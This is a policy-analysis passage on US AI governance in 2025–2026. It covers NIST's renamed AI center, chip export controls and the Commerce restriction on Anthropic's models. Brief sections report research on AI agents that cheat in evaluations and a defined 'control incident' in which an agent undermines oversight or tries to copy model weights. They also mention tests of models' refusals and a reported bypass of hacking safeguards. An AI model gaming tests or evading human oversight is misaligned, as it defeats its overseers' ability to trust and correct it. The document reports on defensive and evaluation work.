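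The statement gave the center six tasks. In November 2026, the web page of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* listed the same tasks almost word for word. "SI" had replaced "AI", and "NIST staff" had replaced two mentions of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The second renaming therefore did not change the mission, and the important differences are between AISI and its successors.

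| Item | AISI's announcements, 2023–24 | CAISI statement, June 2025 | CAISSI page, November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General aim | Safe and trustworthy AI | "Harnessing and securing" commercial AI | Same, with "SI" | Replaced |
| Responsible use | Yes | No | No | Dropped |
| Public safety | Yes, alongside national security | National security only | National security only | Dropped |
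| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Nuclear risks and critical infrastructure | Yes | Not among the examples | Not among the examples | No longer named |
| Cooperation with other agencies on testing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Assessing foreign AI and international competition | No | Yes | Yes | Added |
| Looking for backdoors and foreign influence in rivals' AI | No | Yes | Yes | Added |
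| Opposing "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation | No | Yes | Yes | Added |
| American position | Leadership in AI innovation | "Dominance" of international standards | Same | Strengthened |

The center can still test for risks that are missing from the shorter list, because the list begins with "such as". The instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks" may be a more important limit. Testers can already measure whether a model helps a novice make a dangerous chemical, but demonstrating in advance that a future system will escape its operators' control is much harder. If the center waits for a demonstration, it may begin work only after something has gone wrong.

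The center's task of opposing foreign regulation can also conflict with its testing. The center could find that a type of model gives dangerous biological advice and then have to argue against a foreign law restricting such models. It may still accept foreign rules it considers necessary. But it is industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, so it will probably hear more from companies that dislike a rule than from people the rule protects.

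In March 2026, NIST staff presented slides to an advisory committee listing five priorities for the center (NIST, 2026): spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging its adoption abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. None of the five mentions harm to the public as a concern in itself, though secure deployment may also protect the public.

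### What NIST changed in its other documents

The deletions had started before the first renaming. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent consortium members a revised research agreement, which dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected of them. The agreement included a request to prioritize reducing ideological bias, "to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". Trump had used nearly the same words in EO 14179 about six weeks earlier. NIST therefore linked the deletions to competitiveness, but also to a dispute about ideology.

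The Action Plan then required NIST to remove references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from the AI Risk Management Framework, according to NIST's March 2026 slides. NIST published this voluntary guide in January 2023 to help organizations govern, map, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems.

The order was slow to take effect. Eight months after the plan came out, NIST still listed the revised framework as future work. *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that NIST renamed and updated in September 2026, still linked to the framework, and also to a concept note on applying it to "trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure". NIST was therefore extending the framework to new uses while it had orders to cut it.

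If NIST removes discrimination and false information from the framework, a company that follows it may have less reason to test for them. That would weaken a safety consideration but do little to help the United States compete with China. The White House put the order in a part of the Action Plan about free speech and American values, which suggests that ideology was the main motive.

#### The consortium

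The deletion from the consortium's statement of purpose is the easiest to trace, because two administrations used nearly the same sentence. In 2023, NIST wanted to identify techniques and measurements "to promote development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". The White House's Action Plan repeated most of that sentence but ended it with "promote the development of AI".

On May 29, 2026, NIST published a Federal Register notice renaming the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST (2026) described the aim as promoting "the development and use of AI" and cited the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, EO 14179 and the Action Plan. NIST removed existing wording about safety and gave EO 14179, an order about American leadership, as a reason. On paper, this meets the first three parts of the test for displacement.

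The planned work changed less than the stated purpose. NIST announced that the group would focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, and would promote the use of American AI. But one of its six task groups will help assess the risks and impacts of AI. Another will work with IARPA, a research agency for the intelligence services, on problems such as leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and misinformation. NIST will study misinformation for intelligence analysts even though it has been ordered to remove the word from its general framework.

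NIST also restarted the consortium's group on chemical and biological security. This is good evidence that NIST still takes those dangers seriously, though it also implies that the group had stopped working. The consortium has more than 280 member organizations, and existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the new direction.

### What the center has published

The center's publications are better evidence of its work than its mission statements. The table gives the main ones, along with several joint projects.

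| Period | Name | Publications and projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AISI | Task force on national security testing; joint test of an unreleased model with the UK institute |
| January–June 2025 | AISI, then CAISI | Experiments on hijacking AI agents; second draft of guidelines on misuse |
| July 2025–March 2026 | CAISI | Evaluations of DeepSeek's models and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking; research on agents that cheat in tests; AI Agent Standards Initiative; draft guidance on benchmarks; publications on statistics and on monitoring models after release |
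| April–September 2026 | CAISI | Evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2; publication on Z.ai's GLM-5.3; further joint work with the UK institute; workshop on AI incidents |
| October–November 2026 | CAISSI | Practices for handling incidents in training and testing; chemistry benchmark with Scale AI; draft guidance on measuring uplift |

#### Chinese models

Most of the models that the center has evaluated by name since 2025 are Chinese. In September 2025, it found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and it warned about censorship, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Two months later, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* called that model the most capable from a Chinese company when it came out. By spring 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best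 American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Estimates like this measure national competition, and a body concerned only with preventing harm would have little reason to produce them.

The assessment of GLM-5.2 shows how the same exercise can serve safety. The model refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests CAISI gave it. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved turning known software flaws into working attacks without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese ones. Z.ai had released the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so a user running it privately could remove its refusals. CAISI therefore treated its results as a minimum estimate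 of how easily people could misuse the model.

CAISI also reported results that favored Z.ai. For example, none of the publicly available attacks it tried could hijack GLM-5.2 into following an attacker's instructions. These results make the assessment harder to dismiss as propaganda, even though the center's mission is partly to help American companies win.

The public learns less about American models than about Chinese ones. Leading US developers give the center access to their models before and after release, and the center shares its test results with them confidentially so they can improve their safeguards. Companies may be more willing to expose a weakness in private, and fixing it protects everyone, but outsiders can't check whether it was fixed. A detailed public report describes a Chinese model's weaknesses and mentions American models mainly for comparison.

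#### Agents that cheat

The center has also studied problems that affect models from any country. By March 2026 it had published research on how AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, cheat in evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, and an agent that breaks the rules of a test may also break its operator's rules in real use.

In February 2026 the center started the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers industry standards, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" among the initiative's aims. NIST reasoned that people won't adopt agents they don't trust. This competitiveness argument supports research on security, but it may offer less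 support for a safeguard that customers never notice.

#### Incidents and loss of control

The Action Plan emphasized winning, but it also directed NIST to help prepare for AI failures. More than 400 people took part in a workshop on May 14, 2026, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). There, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed separating attacks on AI systems from harm caused by AI misuse or malfunction. Their examples of harm included a model that helps someone make a bioweapon, an agent that finds unintended ways to meet its goal, and a chatbot that encourages delusions or self-harm. They suggested guidance on such incidents with particular attention to national security and public safety, so public safety was back in the center's plans even though its mission statement had dropped it.

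In October 2026 the center went further, publishing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (NIST, NSA and CISA 2026). The document sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits on its task or human oversight of it.

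The agencies advise developers to give agents only the access they need and to restrict their use of networks, paying particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights. They also advise developers to make sure they can stop an agent quickly, and to expect agents to find and exploit security weaknesses "frequently". After an incident, the agencies say, developers should notify the government and share information with the public.

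This work addresses loss of human control more directly than AISI's announcements of 2023 and 2024 did. It also fits the instruction to study demonstrable risks, since by then developers were dealing with real incidents. The practices are only advice, so a developer that finds them too slow or expensive can ignore them.

#### Uplift

On November 24, 2026, the center published a draft on measuring uplift, which is how much an AI model improves a person's ability to do a task. The public can comment until February 22, 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift matters because a model that repeats a textbook adds little danger, while one that corrects a beginner's mistakes may add a lot. Agreed methods for measuring it have become more useful since Trump's June 2026 order on testing advanced models.

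A month earlier, the company Scale AI had released DualChem, a test it developed with the center. It has 600 questions about chemistry knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. Scale tested roughly 30 models, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as one that might be dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose chemistry as the subject. The partnership began in February 2025, when the center was still called AISI, and continued through both of the center's name changes.

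### Money and staff

There is much less public information about the center's resources than about its mission. The Longterm Wiki, an unsigned reference site, lists a $47.7 million request for NIST's AI work in fiscal year 2025. Even if correct, this figure is weak evidence of the center's resources because it predates the first renaming, covers more than the center, and is a request rather than the amount Congress provided. For the following year, the Trump administration proposed maintaining funding for AI research, according to MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation. None of this shows how many people test models or whether that number has fallen.

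The center has shown signs of both growth and instability. By May 2026 the national security task force had participants from more than ten agencies. Two months later the center's director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months in the job, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Republican representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the center in law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A law could make it harder for the next commerce secretary to change the center's mission with a press release, as Lutnick did.

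### Displaced, narrowed or relabeled?

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the 2025 change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He was largely right about biological, chemical and cyber risks, since the center kept testing for them and the task force and the partnership with Scale continued. If AISI's main purpose was to stop people from using AI to cause mass harm, most of that purpose survived.

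His description doesn't fit the deletions of fairness, responsible use and public safety, which are the best evidence that the competitiveness argument displaced safety. NIST had treated these subjects as part of its work, then removed them from important documents and cited EO 14179 when it rewrote the consortium's purpose. But the administration also objected to work on fairness and misinformation for ideological reasons, and would probably have cut those subjects even without competition from China.

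The change from AISI to CAISI is better described as a narrowing from safety to security. The center kept working on the dangers a defense official would recognize and gained several tasks directed at foreign rivals. Competitiveness was part of the reason, but perhaps not all of it. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, months before Lutnick acted, and a wish for American dominance can't easily explain that decision.

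The narrowing also eased during 2026, when the center took up malfunctions and agents that evade human oversight. Officials could justify that work because uncontrolled agents threaten security and make customers reluctant to buy AI. Work on harms that do neither is harder to justify, such as a biased hiring system that rejects qualified applicants who never find out why. Such harms still get some federal attention because NIST's Information Technology Laboratory runs a program on the risks and impacts of AI, but the center's mission no longer gives it a clear reason to address them.

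## Why did both the tightening and the loosening of chip export controls claim to protect US leadership?

The NIST center's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models is also relevant to assessing BIS, another part of the Commerce Department. BIS decides who abroad may buy the advanced chips needed to train and run large AI models. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the government announced worldwide limits on these chips, stopped sales of one chip to China, and abandoned the worldwide limits. It then allowed sales of that one chip to China again, opened the way for sales of a much faster one, and later tightened the rules for Chinese companies using chips abroad. Officials cited American leadership for most of these decisions.

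### How export licensing works

BIS can require a license to export the goods, software and technology on its Commerce Control List, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). AI chips are on the list because of their performance. BIS measures this as "total processing performance", the number of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with.

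The destination, the buyer and the intended use also affect whether an exporter needs a license. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important one for AI chips is Country Group D:5, which consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Many of the rules apply to a company with a Chinese parent wherever it operates. They can also cover chips that a foreign factory makes with American technology.

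Officials judge each license application under a review policy. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the license unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless they find a reason to grant it. Case-by-case review favors neither outcome. Suppose Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, applies to sell 10,000 chips to a cloud company in Beijing. BIS would almost certainly refuse under a presumption of denial, but it could give the application a real chance of approval by changing the review policy, without taking the chip off the control list.

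### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before President Biden left office, BIS announced a worldwide licensing system called the AI Diffusion Rule. It was an interim final rule, so it took effect before the agency considered public comments, but companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of it. BIS divided countries into three tiers, and the White House gave the export limits in GPUs, the type of chip most used for AI.

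| Destination | Rule for advanced chips |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 close allies | No limit on sales to companies based there |
| Most other countries | No license for orders of up to about 1,700 GPUs; beyond that, presumption of approval until the country reached its allocation of about 50,000, then denial |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, including China | Presumption of denial |

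According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a country in the middle tier could double its chip allocation by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls, energy and security. A company from the middle tier that met strict security standards could also buy more chips, up to the equivalent of 320,000 GPUs over two years. The largest American cloud companies could build data centers in most of the world without further licenses, but they had to keep at least half of their controlled chips in the United States and at least three-quarters in the United States and certain allied countries combined. They could put no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group.

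The Diffusion Rule also included the first US export controls on model weights. These controls covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, as BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explains. They exempted any model whose developer had published the weights, and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. They would therefore have made it harder to move closed models abroad, but anyone could still have downloaded the published ones.

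### Leadership and misuse in the preamble

BIS justified the controls mainly by the danger of misuse. In the preamble to the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it cited an intelligence assessment that AI could support powerful cyberattacks, assist mass surveillance and help people without expertise develop weapons of mass destruction. BIS gave the example of a model that is trained on chemical or biological data and gives an amateur instructions and troubleshooting advice. These are safety considerations, and the export control statute directs BIS to take them seriously.

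BIS also quoted the statute's statement that national security requires the United States to keep its lead in science and technology, but used it to explain why companies were getting four months to prepare. In the opening of the preamble, then, BIS justifies restricting exports by pointing to misuse, and treats leadership as a reason to soften the restrictions.

Officials were less consistent when they announced the rule. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo treated leadership as a limit on the controls, promising that they would not stifle it, while National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan described it as their purpose. He said the country had a responsibility to "preserve and extend American AI leadership", and that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries. The White House also wanted the world's AI to run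 on "American rails", which requires selling many chips abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the rule as an attempt to compromise between spreading American AI and keeping physical control of the most powerful systems.

Opponents of the AI diffusion rule also appealed to US leadership. Nvidia's vice president Ned Finkle accused the administration of seeking to "undermine America's leadership" with more than 200 pages of regulation, according to The National's *US commerce official defends Biden's AI diffusion rules after Nvidia criticisms* (2025). Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* makes a similar claim in its title. Nvidia stood to lose sales, but some AI companies publicly supported the rule.

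### A rescission that took eighteen months

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule and would replace it. Its main reasons, given in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), were that the requirements "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies, and would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". BIS also promised that the day's actions would "maintain global AI dominance".

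BIS didn't dispute its earlier findings about chemical and biological weapons, or explain what would now protect against the misuse of stolen model weights. But it tightened other controls the same day, warning companies that using certain Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, could violate US law. It also warned that supplying chips to train AI models for Chinese companies could require a license if the models might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The law firm Steptoe concluded that BIS had changed its strategy without broadly retreating from AI export controls.

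The announcement left the Diffusion Rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, though Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told his staff not to enforce it. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO, Congress's auditor, whether BIS should have reported the change to Congress. Commerce argued that it had only announced the start of a rulemaking process. GAO disagreed in May 2026. It found that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule, which BIS had to submit to Congress, and that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect.

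The government has five years to pursue export violations, so a later administration could in theory have punished an exporter for relying on a press release. The law firm Pillsbury advised its clients to assess this risk.

BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS then planned to finish by the end of September, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), but missed that date. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) made the formal rescission effective on November 19, 2026.

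That document is also the closest thing to the promised replacement, but it is much narrower, with no worldwide tiers or country allocations. It requires a license for chips going to any data center that gives Chinese companies, or companies from embargoed countries, a large amount of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of the GPUs that the Biden administration used in its figures. BIS also added a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on to China, but exempted American companies operating there if exporters report the sales. It removed the control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

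### The H20 and the H200

While the status of the Diffusion Rule was unsettled, the main dispute moved to direct sales to China. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market to stay within US export limits. The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Commerce Secretary Lutnick defended the reversal on television in July, saying the United States should sell China enough chips, though not its best ones, for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack".

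In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips to China. The payment protected neither safety nor an American lead, and its legality was doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Chinese officials then questioned the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent. By BIS's measure, the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20. BIS put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify for that review, an exporter had to show that:

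- the chip was below set limits on processing performance and memory speed, and already on sale in the United States;
- exports would not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for American customers;
- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau would be no more than half of those to US customers;
- the buyer would screen its own customers and block unauthorized remote access, and the sale would not break the rules on military users; and
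- an independent American laboratory would test each shipment before export.

For example, if Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 200,000 to China. This condition and the one on delays protect the American supply of chips, and the screening requirement is the main protection against misuse. The 25 percent payment isn't one of the conditions.

BIS called the change necessary "to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. Leadership was its only stated reason for relaxing the review, but it never explained how selling better chips to China would preserve an American lead. It also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China, so a Chinese company now had a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

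Few H200 chips reached China at first. Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that the number of licensed buyers grew. But in July 2026 Kessler told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

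Beijing also limited how many H200 chips entered China. In August it let in limited numbers for ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies. Washington had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each buyer, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

The licensing process came under more suspicion in November. The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department had cleared New Matrix, a Beijing firm with an empty office and ties to a blacklisted company, to assemble H200 servers, according to a summary in Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). If the report is accurate, the screening conditions were weaker in practice than on paper. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid investigation* (Revell, Kazin and Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced on November 9 that its chief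 executive was stepping down, and that he had faced an internal investigation into his relationship with an alleged Chinese spy.

BIS released the remote access rule six days later. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal. The rule amends ten parts of the export regulations and probably took much longer than six days to write, so the scandal may have affected its timing more than its contents. BIS's summary doesn't mention changing the January policy on H200s, so case-by-case review appears to remain in place. That policy may not last, since Huang's departure could lead to tighter controls and Congress is debating the annual defense bill, according to The Star's *Jensen Huang’s departure may signal tighter US controls on AI chip exports* (2026).

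### Deny the chips or sell them?

Behind these decisions are two theories of how the United States can use its chips to stay ahead.

| Step | Deny rivals computing power | Keep rivals dependent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advanced AI needs huge numbers of fast chips | Chinese developers like Nvidia's chips and already write software for them |
| 2 | China can't make enough of its own | If they can buy good American chips, they have little reason to switch |
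| 3 | Without American chips, Chinese developers build fewer and weaker models | Chinese chipmakers lose customers and improve more slowly |
| 4 | American models stay ahead | American companies keep the revenue, and Washington can still cut off supply |

The case for denying China chips starts with its limited production. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Two buyers licensed for 100,000 H200s each could match that number, though Huawei's production has probably grown since then. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. The controls may explain the eight-month lag of DeepSeek's 2026 model, but American developers also have more money and started earlier.

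In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Such smuggling supports the theory, because people don't take that risk for chips they could easily replace at home. But it also weakens the theory, because every smuggled chip reduces the effect of the controls. So does every chip that a Chinese company rents in a foreign data center, a gap that BIS tried to close in November 2026.

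The best objection to denial is that it gives China a reason to build a chip industry that the United States can't control. A Chinese chipmaker with few foreign competitors at home has guaranteed customers, and their money pays for better chips. The controls might then give the United States a lead of several years but leave it with a stronger rival afterwards. Whether the lead is worth that depends on how much those years matter, so people who expect very powerful AI soon tend to favor denial.

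There is less evidence for the dependence theory, at least in China. Nvidia's software makes switching difficult, but the theory also holds only if Beijing lets Chinese companies become dependent. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and restricted imports of the H200, and James reports that Chinese-made chips had cornered the domestic market by August 2026. Supporters can reply that China learned from earlier American bans not to rely on American suppliers, and that steady sales from the beginning might have worked. That is possible, but Washington can't undo the effect of those bans, and after several reversals in two years Chinese buyers have no reason to trust that the supply will continue.

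Timing also weakens the argument for keeping China dependent on US chips. A Chinese developer can use an H200 to train a model as soon as the chip arrives, while any damage to China's chip industry would take years to appear.

The theory works better in countries that aren't trying to replace American chips. A government in the Middle East or Latin America that can buy as many as it wants may build its data centers around them, but one limited to 50,000 may look for another supplier. So the complaint that the Diffusion Rule would hurt American leadership was stronger than the case for selling H200s to China.

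### How much can leadership explain?

BIS can cite American leadership as a reason to tighten or loosen chip controls because the goal doesn't settle whether selling chips to China helps or hurts the US. Officials' beliefs about that question determine the decision, and BIS rarely states them. The H200 rule, for example, is compatible with the view that sales keep China dependent on American chips, but BIS never explained how sales would strengthen the American position.

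The goal of protecting US leadership explains what stayed the same between the two administrations better than what changed. Under both presidents, BIS kept a presumption of denial for exports of the most advanced chips to China, and both administrations wanted allies to build on American technology. They disagreed about less advanced chips and about countries that are neither allies nor adversaries, and the goal gives little guidance on either.

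Other motives help explain the changes. Trump's officials rejected the Diffusion Rule partly because it was Biden's, and Kessler called it an attempt to impose "ill-conceived and counterproductive AI policies". Foreign governments disliked being in the second tier, and Nvidia wanted sales. The government also had a financial interest in approving exports because it received a share of the revenue. In November 2026, BIS (2026) took the unusual step of announcing that the remote access rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The policy may therefore have changed more because different people were making it than because BIS had a new idea about US leadership.

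Congress wrote US leadership into the export control statute without specifying how to protect it, so BIS could cite leadership to justify both tightening and loosening controls. Because the statute exempts export controls from most court review, no exporter or member of the public could make BIS reconcile the H200 decision with its earlier ones.

The clearest loss for safety was the control on model weights. BIS had identified a danger, created a protection against it and then abandoned it, citing innovation and dominance, which meets the first three parts of the test for displacement. The fourth is doubtful, because a new administration with many other objections to the Diffusion Rule would probably have dropped the control anyway. The practical loss is also hard to measure, since nobody ever enforced the control.

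In November 2026, BIS returned to misuse as a reason, justifying the remote access rule by the danger that advanced AI could help develop weapons of mass destruction and support cyberattacks. Its concern was now companies from China and other embargoed countries, whereas in 2025 it had also worried about amateurs anywhere in the world getting hold of a powerful model.

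## Why did a government committed to winning the race restrict AI models in 2026?

The Trump administration had already restricted AI because of possible misuse earlier in 2026, before the November chip rule. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreigner use its two newest models, and Anthropic shut them off for everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back a new model at the government's request. The United States was counting on both companies to help it win the race, so these events are the strongest evidence that race framing does not simply push safety aside.

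### A model too dangerous to release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, it found flaws that human researchers had missed for decades in widely used systems. Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous for the public and gave it only to the government and a few dozen technology and cybersecurity companies, in a program called Project Glasswing.

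By early May the administration was considering a system in which developers would give the government "first access" to such models. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued that the administration had no authority to require this and should build on existing voluntary testing instead.

The White House rejected a first draft of an order that month. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other partners, while some people in the industry wanted 14. The final order allowed 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order also added a consulting role for the commerce secretary.

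### The order of June 2

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It then acknowledges that advanced AI brings new national security concerns, and sets up a voluntary review:

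- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyber operations.
- Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The government and the developer together choose those partners, which get early access so that they can better protect critical infrastructure.

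The order also states that nothing in its section on these models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This prevented officials from using that section to create a licensing system, but left in place the powers agencies already had under other laws, including export controls.

Leadership is the context for the order, but the review exists because of the danger of cyberattacks. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the order as an attempt to reconcile the administration's opposition to regulation with risks it could no longer ignore. The order's classified tests cover only cyberattacks. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that about a week after the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks,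 biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research automated to the point that it accelerates the other risks.

### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers then reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking, and the administration learned of it.

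At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a license before the company gave either model to any "foreign person", including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Newstimes. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

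Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter didn't restrict. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases of advanced models.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a license for particular exports. The requirement applies immediately, without a public proposal or comments, and the department doesn't normally publish the letter. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, sometimes as a first step toward a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic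 "Export Controls Directive"*. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments hadn't reviewed the Anthropic restriction and didn't need to.

### Is using a model an export?

Under Lutnick's letter, if a Canadian engineer working in Chicago asked Fable 5 to check some code, her use of the model counted as an export to Canada. It counted even though she received only an answer from a server, not the model's weights or source code.

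If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, export law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The dispute is about whether answering the engineer's question counts as a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably doesn't, because BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone isn't a release. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked this power.

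One of the government's two possible replies is that access to a model can give away some of its technology through distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But someone can also work backward from a finished program to its source code, and the regulations still don't treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

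The other reply is that some answers are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This argument is better, but it supports blocking only dangerous answers. To justify blocking every answer, the government would need to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

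Lutnick also cited a regulation on military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but he required a license for people from every foreign country. The other law he cited allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked him whether he had followed that law's requirements for public notice and consultation with other agencies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may have little reason to rule.

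The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Commerce could in principle have classified the models themselves as controlled items, but that it had removed the category that would have covered model weights when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025. But Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes the category as one that BIS wasn't enforcing, and the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect at the time. BIS might therefore have revived the control, though that would have meant returning to a rule it had condemned.

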